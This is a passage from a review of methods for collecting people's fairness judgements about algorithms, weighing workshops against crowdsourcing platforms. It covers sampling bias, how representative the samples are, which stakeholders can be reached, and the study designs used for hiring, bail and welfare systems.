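Every team ended up combining conditional statistical parity with counterfactual fairness, and one also added consistency. A count of the individual rankings would have picked out the same pair, because they had the most first places. Conditional statistical parity also appeared in 15 of the 18 lists. But the count could not have shown how to use the two together. One participant proposed checking the model with conditional statistical parity, then applying counterfactual fairness to "judge him a second time" if someone complained. This appeals procedure was not among the eight options. Discussion changed few first choices here, but it produced a new proposal that a larger survey could test.

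### When the right option is missing

From 2011, families in San Francisco could rank as many of the city's public schools as they liked, including all 72 elementary schools. An algorithm then assigned children so as to satisfy those rankings as far as places allowed. The school district hoped for diverse classrooms and equal access to good schools, but by 2018 its board had voted to redesign the system. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, interviewed parents and studied the district's documents. They argue that the system relied on three assumptions common to methods that elicit and add up preferences:

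1. **Each person has fixed preferences among the options.** In fact, parents put their lists together from school tours, scattered websites and other parents' advice. White, better-off parents acknowledged that their peers strongly preferred a small set of schools, often those with more children like their own.
2. **Those preferences express everything that matters to the person.** A parent with no car may be unable to choose a distant school without a bus route. The African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, which nobody could request by ranking the schools that already existed.
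3. **Adding up the preferences shows what is best for the group.** Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated by race and income.

Robertson and Salehi conclude that preferences are a useful signal but that people also need ways to discuss the options and the rules. They acknowledge that adding up preferences can work well when stakeholders have fairly equal power and resources.

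The third step is convincing for San Francisco but less so for fairness metrics. Parents there were competing for places for their own children. Someone who judges a hiring model may be considering a rule for strangers, and can set self-interest aside more easily. A job applicant is closer to the parents' position because they have something to lose.

The case also provides too little support for the proposed remedy. Robertson and Salehi recommend public deliberation, but they describe no meeting of families that improved the system. Their example of a successful intervention is a set of computer simulations that Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student, presented to district officials in 2014. The officials then rejected a plan to give local children priority over children from underserved neighbourhoods. Better-off parents also defended their lists strongly, and would presumably do the same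 in a meeting. Two of the paper's other suggestions amount to better questionnaires, in which families could state how much they value distance or language programmes, or which groups of children should have priority.

The second step does carry over. Someone who thinks an employer's past choices don't measure merit, or who wants a person to read every application, cannot say so by picking Model 1 or Model 2. If 55% of 837 people choose Model 2, the researcher learns fairly precisely how people choose between the two, but not how many would reject both. Asking another thousand people the same question would not reveal that either. This is a good reason to reject the premise that scale matters most, at least until someone has checked that the options include what people want.

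In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) let people write their own fairness criteria, again for credit rating. They met 18 people individually for about 95 minutes each. Participants first explained in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then showed them eight existing metrics as examples and helped them turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check. When the software could not handle an idea, a researcher wrote the code during the session.

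The participants produced 47 criteria. Fifteen used a single existing metric, and eight combined several. Six compared outcomes in a new way, and 18 set rules for how the model should reach its decisions, such as giving credit history more weight than anything else. All but one participant wrote at least one criterion that went beyond a single metric from the list. Even the 15 criteria that used a single existing metric often applied it to unexpected groups. Only two concerned age or gender, and the rest protected people by characteristics such as having an unskilled job. Thirteen participants reasoned from other people's position, while five drew on their own disadvantages, including an immigrant who had once been rejected for being one.

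Some of the new criteria were less new than they appear. Three of the six new outcome measures used the share of creditworthy people whom the model wrongly rejects, a standard statistic that the researchers had left off their list. Ten of the 18 rules only excluded certain information, such as gender or whether the applicant had a telephone, from the training data. This has the same weakness as deleting race from hiring records, because other entries can act as proxies for what was removed. After a lecture that covered this weakness, Pierson's students became more willing to let a program use gender. People who write criteria without knowing about it may therefore ask for something that doesn't give them what they want.

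The participants in the 2026 study did not meet each other. They could change the question because each had an hour and a half with someone who would listen and could write code. A platform could add a comment box to any questionnaire, but it would still need people to read the comments and work out what they mean for the model.

### Whether participation survives being scaled up

Some critics think participation loses substance as it grows. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) consider models such as GPT-4 in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*. Companies train these models on vast amounts of general data, and other developers adapt them for many uses. Companies already gather people's views on the models. For example, crowdworkers compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to give the kind the workers prefer. In another project, Anthropic invited about 1,000 American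 adults, chosen to be representative, to vote on rules for its model or propose their own. It kept rules most people agreed on and dropped more controversial ones.

Suresh and colleagues argue that such exercises run into a "participatory ceiling" for two reasons. The companies that control the models have little incentive to share decisions with outsiders. Also, people know most about particular places and problems, but a general-purpose model has no particular setting. A high-school teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in the classroom, but teaching experience is not much help with an abstract question such as whether it matters more for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions.

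They propose moving most participation closer to where people use the systems. Non-profits, unions or local governments would oversee shared data and standards for a whole field, such as healthcare. People affected by a particular use would then decide whether they wanted it. In one example, patient groups pool recordings of different accents to improve a tool that transcribes medical appointments, and each clinic's patients and staff help decide whether to adopt it. The examples are hypothetical and don't test the proposal.

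The argument about abstract questions is persuasive, but it applies equally to workshops. A hundred workshops on whether a model should be respectful would have the same trouble as a survey of 1,000 people. The record so far also doesn't prove that the ceiling is fixed, since it mostly shows how companies have chosen to consult people. Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *Participation versus scale*, where they describe the tensions as "not irresolvable but contingent". Companies develop AI centrally, define the relevant public by calculation and treat its input as a means to an end, whereas community projects spread the work out, let groups define themselves and value participation for its own sake. Young and colleagues argue that participation needs investment of its own, just as commercial AI needed large investments to grow.

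A lender that builds a model for its own customers is in a better position than the developer of a general model, because it can ask people about real loans in places they know. A company that sells one screening tool to thousands of employers is between the two, because its customers hire for different jobs, and lacking a qualification may justify rejecting an applicant for one job but be irrelevant to another.

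### What participatory projects do in practice

Participatory design promises a share in decisions, but most projects offer much less. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers that described participatory work on AI systems:

| Feature | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Stakeholders helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the stakeholders | 74 |
| Researchers elicited preferences or values | 68 |
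| Researchers did so and met participants only once | 57 |
| Stakeholders could influence the model, for example its inputs or cut-offs | 8 |
| The project aimed to involve stakeholders in setting the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Community stakeholders took part throughout | 3 |
| Stakeholders could rule out AI | 0 |

The 68 projects used surveys and interviews as well as role-play and storyboards, so these figures describe participatory research in general, not just workshops. The zero is also partly a result of how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers. They looked for papers that described the design of an AI system, so they would probably have missed a community that refused one at the outset. Still, strikingly few projects gave people any say over the model.

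Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners from these projects. Several blamed limited participation on tight schedules, funding and managers' targets. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues are less sure, and warn that token participation can harm the people involved or replace more meaningful involvement.

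Another interviewee had asked people to make pairwise comparisons, choosing repeatedly between two ways of allocating resources. Some began by caring only about resources near them. As they compared options, they started to wonder whether poverty and income should count too, and by the end many had quite different priorities. So people can change their minds just by answering questions, and a researcher who records only their first answers may miss their later views.

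The survey weakens the usual comparison between workshops and platforms. If an employer shows nine people the two finished hiring models, asks which they prefer and never sees them again, it gets much the same information as it would from a questionnaire, but from far fewer people. The employer has already set the agenda. The case for a workshop depends on giving participants time to learn, argue and propose alternatives, and then acting on what they propose.

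Newer reviews barely change these proportions. Kim and colleagues found that participants had led or helped to start a few of the 37 projects they reviewed, but they drew partly on the same survey by Delgado and colleagues to find those projects. Lupetti and colleagues began with 202 articles published between 2019 and mid-2025 and kept the 26 that dealt with participatory design, social justice and AI systems together. This selection favours researchers who take participation seriously, so it cannot show what is typical. Lupetti and colleagues also rely partly on Delgado and colleagues for their conclusion that most participatory AI remains performative.

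Lupetti and colleagues also cite research by Harrington and colleagues, who argue that design workshops reflect the expectations of a white, young and fairly wealthy design culture. Other participants may undervalue the experience of people who don't share that culture, even when the organiser invited them because of that experience. More time to talk would not necessarily solve this. It might partly help to let people discuss a question as a group but give their own judgements in private, as van Berkel and colleagues did in their Mechanical Turk study.

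## Who can be reached through a crowdsourcing platform

Nakao and Yokota's fourth premise is that platforms reach more diverse people than a meeting in one place can. A sample can be more diverse because it is larger, because it better resembles the general population, or because it includes people with different stakes in the decision, such as a loan applicant and a loan officer. A platform can supply a larger sample, but whether that sample resembles the general population or includes the people a system affects depends on who joins and how the study reaches them.

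### How people come to answer a study

On Mechanical Turk, a researcher posted a task with a price, and any worker who met the researcher's conditions could pick it from a list. Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022), in *Replication*, used the customary conditions, which required workers to be in the United States, to have completed more than 50 tasks, and to have had over 95% of their past work approved. Amazon's figure of 500,000 workers in 190 countries was not a recent count (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026). Tang and colleagues cite research that put the working population at about 7,000, because very active workers finished many tasks before others could get to them. The platform has since closed on schedule (Amazon, *FAQs*, 2026).

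Prolific controls who may join. Most applicants go onto a waitlist, from which Prolific invites people whose demographics and expertise researchers currently need, according to its *What is the sign-up waitlist?* page. The wait can last from hours to months. Prolific asks those it invites for a photo of an identity document and a selfie video, according to its *Verifying your identity FAQ*. They also need a mobile phone and a PayPal account.

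| | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Closed | Open |
| Members | Over 500,000 (old count) | Over 245,000 active within 90 days (April 2026) |
| Countries and territories | 190 | 40 |
| Pay | Often a few cents a task | At least $8 an hour, $12 recommended |

The membership figure for Prolific comes from *What's New* (Osbourne, 2026), a company announcement. Prolific also advertises more than 300,000 participants, but this section uses the lower figure because it has a definition and a date.

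If a researcher sets no filters, the study is open to every Prolific member. Prolific spreads access among them, and those with access then take places first come, first served. Prolific warns in *How do I choose who takes my study?* that it cannot guarantee the demographics of such a sample. Researchers can instead filter members by their profile answers, set quotas, or put their own screening questions at the start. But profile answers go out of date. *Determining the Relationship Between People's Explicit and Implicit Preferences* describes a Prolific sample that missed its quotas because some members had filled in their profiles up to several years earlier.

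For the UK and the US only, Prolific also offers "representative" samples of at least 300 people. The standard version divides the population into 50 cells (five age brackets, five ethnic groups and two sexes) and fills each in proportion to census figures. If places are still empty after 48 hours, the researcher can drop the age limits on them. Education and income play no part. Nor can a researcher combine the sample with most other filters, so Prolific does not offer a representative sample of, say, people who have applied for a loan. (Prolific states the opposite on its pricing page, but its guidance on representative samples is more specific.)

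Recruiting people this way is cheap. A 20-minute task at the recommended $12 an hour pays each person $4, so 837 people would earn $3,348. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists an additional fee of one third for university researchers, which brings the total to $4,464. Rupert and colleagues spent more than that on two focus groups with 15 people in total. The low pay also affects who answers, since $12 an hour may be worthwhile for a student or a parent at home but probably not for a judge.

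### How far members resemble the public

Pollsters normally choose people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. Jerit and Barabas (2023) explain that crowdsourced samples can count as nonprobability samples because nobody selects the respondents from such a list. Respondents select themselves twice, first by joining the platform and then by choosing a particular study.

Tang and colleagues measured how much this matters. In February 2022 they put 30 questions about online privacy and security to three samples of 800 Americans. The Pew Research Center had asked 4,272 adults from its panel the same questions in June 2019. Pew recruits the panel by random sampling and lends tablets to members who have no internet access. The last row of the table below shows how much each sample's answers differed from Pew's on average. For a yes-or-no question, the difference is the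 gap between the percentages who said yes. For questions with more options, it is the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the two samples to match.

| | Pew, weighted to match US adults | Prolific "representative" | Prolific, balanced by sex only | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50 or over | 46% | 42% | 11% | 12% |
| No education beyond high school | 38% | 13% | 13% | 8% |
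| College graduates | 30% | 53% | 52% | 66% |
| Black | 12% | 13% | 4% | 13% |
| Men | 48% | 49% | 50% | 68% |
| Average gap in answers | – | 13 points | 14 points | 29 points |

Quotas for age, sex and race brought Prolific's sample close to the population on those traits but did not correct for education. The Mechanical Turk figures look worse partly because 39% of respondents there failed a simple check that they were answering sensibly.

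The gap between platform members and the public also depended heavily on the kind of question. In Prolific's representative sample, it averaged 23 points for factual knowledge, because members knew more about online privacy than the public does. It averaged only 7 points for beliefs about what rights people ought to have, such as a right to remove embarrassing photos from search results. These beliefs are the survey's closest match to fairness judgements, so the result is encouraging for platforms. But there were only four belief questions, and the sample was off by about 10 and 13 points on two of them. Some of the difference may reflect real changes in opinion, since nearly three years and a pandemic separated the surveys.

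The demographics of samples vary between studies. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) used a group of 83 Prolific members that was 19% Black and only 3.4% Hispanic. *Patterns between evidence seeking behaviors, reasoning, and cognitive reflection* reports an August 2024 sample of 2,951 that was designed to match the US population in age and gender, and did so closely. A platform's membership can also change suddenly. Prolific's *We recently went viral on TikTok* explains that after a viral video about the platform unbalanced its pool, the company credited fees to some researchers and temporarily made representative samples free.

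*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* compares 13,053 respondents from nine sources. Samples with demographic quotas resembled the population more closely in attitudes as well as demographics. But these samples often contained less careful answers, though two attention checks early in the study helped.

### When an unbalanced sample gives a wrong answer

Having too many graduates in a sample distorts a result only if graduates answer differently from other people. The error is the surplus of graduates multiplied by the difference in opinion. If a sample has 23 percentage points too many graduates, and graduates are 20 points more likely than others to favour Model 2 in the hiring example, the sample overstates support for Model 2 by 0.23 × 20, or 4.6 percentage points.

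Agis Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, looked for such differences among 1,000 annotators, people who label data to train a model. Half came from Mechanical Turk and half from Prolific. Each saw 20 pairs of online comments, often offensive, that differed only in the group they mentioned, such as a religion. The annotators said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete only one of the two comments, then guessed what the average American would say.

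Age, politics and education all made a difference to people's own answers, while gender and race made no significant difference. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times as high among people with only a high-school education as among graduates, 0.85 times as high among people aged 38 or over as among younger people, and 0.81 times as high among political independents as among Democrats. (The paper's discussion reverses the finding on age, but its own figures point this way.)

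These differences are smaller than they may sound. If graduates accepted unequal treatment in 30% of cases, an odds ratio of 0.79 would put people with a high-school education at about 25%. A sample with 23 points too many graduates would overestimate the acceptance rate by only about one point. The researchers also chose the comments on which earlier annotators disagreed most, so the differences might be even smaller for easier cases.

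Crowdsourced samples can also differ from the public in their politics. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) asked 329 Prolific members in the US to rate from 1 to 7 how fair it was for a tool like COMPAS to use each of eight facts about a defendant in bail decisions. They recruited extra conservatives and men because the platform has too few of both, but the sample was still 51% liberal, compared with 33% of the public. Graduates made up 61% of the sample and 30% of the public.

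Conservatives rated most of the inputs fairer than liberals did. The average rating rose by 0.24 points with each step along a five-step scale from very liberal to very conservative. Even if all the surplus liberals in the sample had replaced people three steps to their right, the overall average would be off by only about 0.13 points. People of every political leaning ranked the inputs in nearly the same order, with the current charge near the top and race at the bottom. A developer could therefore learn which inputs people find least fair from a politically lopsided sample.

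Researchers can correct for imbalances in a sample by giving more weight to the answers of under-represented groups. Tang and colleagues did this for age, sex, education and race, and also dropped careless respondents and older people with no college education. For Prolific's representative sample, these steps reduced the average gap only from 13 points to 11, so most of the gap came from something other than the traits they had measured. People who join a survey platform are presumably more comfortable online than others of the same age and education, a difference that census data don't measure.

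### Why more answers do not remove the bias

If people are split evenly between Model 1 and Model 2, but supporters of Model 2 are one and a half times as likely to join a platform and take the survey, the survey will show 60% support for Model 2. Getting more people to answer will not reduce this 10-point error.

Statisticians combine this kind of error with the luck of the draw by adding the squared bias to the variance. For a share near one half, the variance of a random sample of *n* people is 0.25/*n*. With 837 people and a bias of 10 points, the total is

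0.10² + 0.25/837 ≈ 0.0103.

An unbiased random sample has the same total when 0.25/*n* = 0.0103, or *n* ≈ 24. So 837 answers with a 10-point bias are about as accurate as 24 answers from people chosen at random. The table below gives the equivalent random sample size for other cases.

| Bias | 44 people | 837 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 837 | 10,000 |
| 2 points | 41 | 358 | 588 |
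| 5 points | 31 | 89 | 99 |
| 10 points | 16 | 24 | 25 |

A large sample is still useful when the bias is 2 points, but when the bias is 10 points, increasing the sample from 837 people to 10,000 adds the equivalent of one person.

Such errors occurred in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, which could later be checked against official records. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined two American surveys with more than 10,000 respondents each. In March 2021, one overestimated uptake by 16 percentage points and the other by 9. Their large samples gave them tiny margins of error, which made the wrong estimates look certain.

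An Indian case is more extreme. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared a non-probability survey that typically had 25,000 respondents a week with a designed survey of about 2,700. By the same kind of calculation as in the table, the larger survey was typically only as accurate as a random sample of 2 people, and the smaller one as a random sample of 9. Neither country's surveys used a crowdsourcing platform, and people who answer health surveys may differ from others more on vaccination than on hiring models. But a researcher who asks about hiring models has no official record to check the answers against and may never learn how large the bias was.

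For this reason, the American Association for Public Opinion Research calls it misleading to report a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample (Langer, 2026). A 6-point bias would make a 49% minority for Model 2 look like a 55% majority.

Workshops are biased samples too, since their organisers recruit through one firm's database or through personal contacts. With the same 10-point bias, 44 workshop participants would give an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 16 people, ignoring any influence participants have on each other. A platform would then supply 19 times as many people but only one and a half times as much information about the overall split. This bias is a reason to doubt both methods as opinion polls, but it doesn't favour workshops.

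A large sample still helps a researcher who wants to hear from many kinds of people. People with no education beyond high school made up only 13% of Prolific's representative sample in the study by Tang and colleagues, but in a sample of 800 that is 104 people, more than twice the total attendance at Woodruff and colleagues' workshops. The researcher can analyse this group's answers separately, provided its members are reasonably typical of others with the same education.

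### People with a stake in the decision

Even a representative sample of the public can misrepresent the people a system affects, because those people are often a minority. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked Americans whether a public servant or an AI program should decide claims for welfare benefits. The program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more people. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the program).

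The sample was representative in age, sex and ethnicity. Of the 506 people who answered for themselves, 21% were claimants, and they were on average 5.9 points less willing to use the program than non-claimants. The average for the whole sample was therefore about 1 point below the non-claimants' average but nearly 5 points above the claimants', so a government that followed it would mostly be following the views of non-claimants.

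Six points out of 100 is a modest difference, but a further study suggests it reflects different priorities. Dong and colleagues had 402 Americans, half of them claimants, choose between pairs of AI programs that varied in speed and accuracy. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, while both groups gave accuracy fairly similar weight.

Other people may not be able to answer accurately on the claimants' behalf. Dong and colleagues surveyed 1,462 people in the UK, about half of whom were receiving Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit, and paid them extra for guessing the other group's answers correctly. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to use the program by 4.2 points, while claimants' guesses about non-claimants were not significantly wrong. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits in the past, did not detectably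 improve the guesses. The annotators in the study by Agis Lerner and colleagues likewise tended to assume that others agreed with them. Their own answers matched their guesses about the average American 73% to 90% of the time, depending on the group.

The bail study offers weaker evidence that experience matters. About 15% of the respondents, or some 48 people, had attended a bail hearing. They rated the use of a defendant's juvenile record as less fair than other respondents did, by 0.8 points for serious offences and 0.7 for minor ones. Their ratings of the other six inputs did not differ significantly from everyone else's.

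Grgić-Hlača and colleagues present this part of their study as exploratory, and the findings should be treated that way until someone replicates them. Leaving politics aside, they tested nine characteristics against eight inputs, making 72 comparisons. Three were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The group who had attended a bail hearing could include defendants, their relatives, victims and lawyers, who may have drawn quite different lessons from it. Since nobody was randomly assigned to attend a hearing, the study cannot show that attending changed anyone's view.

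### Which stakeholders a platform can find

When a system affects a specific group, researchers often recruit members of that group directly. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021) studied a tool modelled on one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones in a report of suspected child abuse, the county's tool gives staff a risk score to help them decide whether to investigate. The researchers wanted to hear from parents and from social workers who had investigated such reports, so they wrote to social work departments at four public universities, contacted parent groups, and posted on their own social media.

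The researchers recruited eight social work students and four parents and met with each by video for about 90 minutes. Participants examined invented cases modelled on the county's data, compared pairs of families, and considered three definitions of fairness for each of five characteristics, such as the family's race or the child's age. They endorsed equal accuracy across groups in 67% of these judgements, equal rates of high-risk predictions in 43%, and leaving the characteristic out of the model in 42%. One participant opposed using race because it would make "room for systemic racism", while another wanted the tool to use race to counteract bias. The researchers saw no difference in pattern between students and parents, but they could hardly have detected one with groups this small.

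Recruiting participants directly did not produce a sample of the people most affected. Three of the eight students had no experience as social workers, and all eight were under 35. None of the four parents was Black, although the over-representation of Black children in the child welfare system is one of the field's main controversies. Two of the parents had only adult children. The researchers had asked for parents in general, whether or not anyone had reported them to the authorities. A platform could probably have supplied a larger and more varied group of parents within a day, but it would have been hard to find the county's call screeners or families under investigation there.

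How easily a researcher can find a group through a platform depends mainly on how common the group is among members. To find *m* people from a group that makes up a fraction *q* of members, a researcher has to screen about *m*/*q* people. To illustrate with made-up fractions, if 5% of members applied for a loan last year, finding 100 of them would take about 2,000 short screening questionnaires. If one member in 1,000 were a loan officer, finding 100 would take about 100,000 questionnaires, a large part of Prolific's active membership across 40 countries. Job seekers and borrowers are therefore easy to reach, though some people may claim experience they lack to qualify.

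Existing profile filters avoid the cost of screening. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used Prolific's filters to recruit people who had served on a jury, been the victim of a crime or been to prison. Tang and colleagues used other filters to recruit 197 transgender people and 79 Indigenous people in eight days, many more than a workshop would usually attract. Nakao and Yokota's premise is right for groups like these.

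Professionals are also becoming easier to find. Osbourne reports that verified experts are Prolific's fastest-growing group, up 50% in one quarter, with especially strong growth in finance and law. Platforms were a poor place to look for loan officers in 2023, when Nakao and Yokota made their argument, and may now be a reasonable one. But an expert in finance may never have decided on a loan, and a bank that wants to know how its own officers will use a model still has to ask them.

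Other groups remain mostly out of reach:

- **Defendants.** A former prisoner can join Prolific, but a person in a cell awaiting a bail decision can't answer an online survey, and few members will have received a score from any one court's tool.
- **People offline or without documents.** Prolific requires a phone, a camera and an identity document, so it excludes some of the people who are most likely to depend on public services.
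- **Children.** Prolific admits only adults, so a study of the Allegheny tool could not include the children whom the tool is meant to protect.
- **People in unsupported countries.** Prolific's list includes no country in Africa or South Asia, although the company sometimes invites individuals from elsewhere. Kiva could not use it to consult most borrowers in those regions.
- **Speakers of other languages.** Prolific's representative samples admit only people who are fluent in the country's language. An American loan applicant who speaks mainly Spanish would be left out, which may be one reason why Hispanic people made up 8% of the bail study's sample and 18% of the population.

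A bank or a court can reach many of these people without a platform. It already has contact details for everyone who applied for a loan or appeared before a judge, and could send them all a questionnaire. Many would not reply, and some would worry that their answers might affect their case, so the sample would have its own selection bias, but everyone in it would have a stake in the decision. Nakao and Yokota compare only workshops and platforms, so they leave out the method that best combines a large sample with relevant respondents.

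### The public's own claim

The general public also has a right to be heard about some systems, including people who have never been defendants or claimants, because courts and welfare offices act in the public's name and spend its money. Dong and colleagues add two practical reasons for asking the public. Public opinion shapes the laws that govern these systems, and people who lose trust in one agency's AI also lose trust in other agencies' AI. The local community is also an indirect recipient of bail decisions, since it lives with the consequences when a judge releases or detains someone.

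This argument supports large samples only when they are drawn from the people with a stake in the system. For a county's bail tool, those people are the county's residents. Even if all 245,000 active Prolific members lived in the United States, a county that is home to one American in 300 would have only about 800 of them, and many of those would not see the study or would choose not to take part. A national sample includes many people who will never live under the system they are judging.

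The people a system directly affects have their own stake in it, even when the wider public has one too. In the American welfare study, 79% of those who answered for themselves had no claim that the program could wrongly reject. They had a legitimate interest in how the government spends money, but a wrongly rejected claimant could lose the money for that month's rent. If researchers publish only the combined average, readers cannot tell how far the two groups disagree. Researchers can easily report the groups separately if they asked participants which group they belonged to and recruited enough claimants to give a reliable figure.

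The public has a weaker claim to be a stakeholder in a private employer's hiring tool, because most people will never apply to that employer and their taxes do not pay for its mistakes. But many have looked for work and can imagine being one of the ten applicants. Crowdworkers who judge such a tool are therefore somewhere between outsiders and stakeholders, and a researcher can ask each of them about recent job applications to find out which they are closer to.

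## The kinds of fairness judgement that can be collected online

Online participants have no facilitator to explain the question, so researchers have to ask about fairness through tasks that a person can finish unaided, usually in under half an hour. They have built at least five kinds of task, and the table below applies each to the ten job applicants.

| What the participant does | Example from the hiring case | What the researcher works out |
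|---|---|---|
| Rates a rule, an input or a decision | "How fair is Model 2, from 0 to 6?" | Average ratings |
| Judges concrete outcomes | Sees whom each model selects, then rates the results or picks one | Which outcomes people favour |
| Answers questions that adapt to earlier answers | "Would you give up 8 points of accuracy for equal selection rates?" | That person's limit |
| Corrects a model | Marks the rejection of a qualified Black applicant as unfair | A retrained model |
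| Chooses how to build a model | Decides whether the model may use race | A vote on each step |

A researcher who picks the wrong task can end up with hundreds of precise answers to a question the employer didn't need to ask.

### Rating a rule

In the simplest task, people read a description of something and rate how fair it is on a scale. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people to rate the inputs to a bail tool. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate whole algorithms. They recruited 1,200 Americans through Prolific and kept 1,193, of whom 598 read about hiring and 595 about bail.

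In the hiring experiment, participants read that an algorithm trained on past human decisions scores job applicants and recommends whom to interview. What they read next depended on chance:

- **Affirmative.** Among people with similar qualifications, the algorithm is more likely to recommend members of groups that have historically faced discrimination.
- **Discriminatory.** It is more likely to recommend members of historically favoured groups.
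- **Fair.** It is equally likely to recommend people whatever their group.
- **Control.** No further information.

Participants never saw the words "affirmative" or "discriminatory". They rated how fair and objective the algorithm was, and how much they trusted and supported it. Because participants were randomly assigned to read different descriptions, the researchers could attribute differences in average ratings, beyond random variation, to the descriptions.

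In hiring, people rated the fair algorithm above the affirmative one on every measure, and rated the discriminatory one lowest. They also thought the affirmative algorithm was less fair than the control, about which they knew almost nothing. In the bail experiment, they rated the affirmative algorithm no better than the discriminatory one.

Lima and colleagues also had some participants first read two paragraphs about historical injustice, which made no detectable difference. In the hiring experiment, those participants joined a week after the rest, so assignment was not fully random. In the bail experiment, everyone joined over the same period, and the result was the same.

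The averages don't show some disagreement among participants. In hiring, the more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm. In bail, White participants rated the affirmative algorithm less fair than other participants did. Neither politics nor race affected ratings of the fair algorithm. Lima and colleagues conclude that liberals consider affirmative hiring algorithms as good as fair ones, while conservatives consider them as unfair as discriminatory ones. This conclusion is slightly stronger than their results support, because the link with politics was significant for trust and support but not for fairness ratings. The link was also weak. The description people read accounted for about 19% of the variation in fairness ratings for hiring, and differences in how liberals and conservatives responded to it accounted for about 2%.

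Some of this disagreement may be about which groups, if any, are marginalised, rather than about fairness. The descriptions named no groups, so participants had to supply their own. Asked later which groups they considered marginalised, 82% mentioned racial minorities, 23% mentioned women or men, 16% people with low incomes and 13% LGBTQ+ people. A low rating for the affirmative algorithm could come from someone who opposes priority for any group, or from someone who would support it but thinks no group still needs it.

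Ratings also don't show what trade-offs people would make. Someone who gives one model a 4 and another a 5 hasn't said how many extra mistakes they would accept to get the second.

### Rating models when the groups differ

Kleinberg and colleagues' proof depends on groups having different rates of the outcome, such as re-arrest. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, wanted to know how people judge fairness in that situation. They chose a hospital's cancer-prediction system but did not tell participants how common cancer was in each group, because such figures are hard to interpret. For example, a model that always predicts "no cancer" is very accurate for a group in which cancer is rare. Participants instead saw how accurate a model was when trained on each race separately. The study therefore tests reactions to a known gap in accuracy, which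 is only a stand-in for a difference in underlying rates.

In one question, the model trained on Race A was 88% accurate, the model trained on Race B was 78% accurate, and there was three times as much data for Race A. Participants rated three possible final systems from 1 to 7:

| Final system | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Both races at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
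| Both races at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Gap preserved | 88% | 78% |

Participants preferred systems that treated the races equally when the separate models were equally accurate. When the models' accuracy differed by 10 points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that preserved the gap. Its rating was clearly higher than the compromise's, but its lead over the system with higher accuracy for both races was less certain.

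The cause of the accuracy gap also seemed to affect participants' choices. When the race with the more accurate model had 3 or 20 times as much training data, participants did not significantly prefer any one of the three systems. They favoured preserving the gap more clearly when that race had less data, which meant that a shortage of data could not explain the gap.

Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that people accept differences they regard as legitimate. But calling 88% and 78% fairer than 88% and 88% is odd, because the second pair would help patients of Race B without harming those of Race A. Participants may have doubted that a joint model could do so well or, as Tong and colleagues suggest, treated the original figures as a reference point. Because participants only gave ratings, the study cannot show whether any of them would choose the worse system for their own hospital.

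Tong and colleagues recruited participants through university mailing lists, student residences and LinkedIn groups about data science, rather than using crowdworkers. Of the 380 people who started, 186 never finished and 109 did not meet the researchers' other conditions, which included giving similar answers when a question appeared twice. This consistency check removes careless people, but also anyone whose views were still unsettled. Among the 85 who remained, 52 rated their own knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint of the scale.

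### Judging the outcomes themselves

People may like the sound of a rule but dislike its results, so some researchers show them the results. Participants can choose between two outcomes. Yokota and Nakao had 837 crowdworkers do this repeatedly, and used their choices to estimate how much weight people give each metric. Participants can also rate several outcomes one at a time, and the researcher compares the ratings.

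In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) asked 480 Prolific members to rate the fairness of a ranking from 1 to 6. In the scenario, a school district's committee ranks eight students for merit scholarships, which fall in $1,000 steps from $8,000 for the top student to $1,000 for the last. Before rating the proposed ranking, participants saw it alongside each student's grade and group and the total award for each group.

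Each of the 12 versions had 40 participants. The versions differed in group size, whether the grades were close together, and whether the groups were Black and White or had the invented labels "purple" and "yellow". In each version, participants judged seven kinds of ranking, with each group in turn having the higher grades.

The researchers built the rankings to score differently on two fairness metrics. Attribute Rank Parity (ARP) counts how often each group's student ranks higher across all pairs of one student from each group. Normalized Discounted Cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL) measures whether both groups appear in proportion in the top one, top two, top three and so on, with the most weight on the highest places.

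Suppose a ranking of four White and four Black students puts two White students first, then all four Black students, then the other two White students. Each group ranks higher in 8 of the 16 pairs of one White and one Black student, and each receives $18,000, so the ranking is perfectly fair by ARP. It does worse on NDKL because White students hold the top two places.

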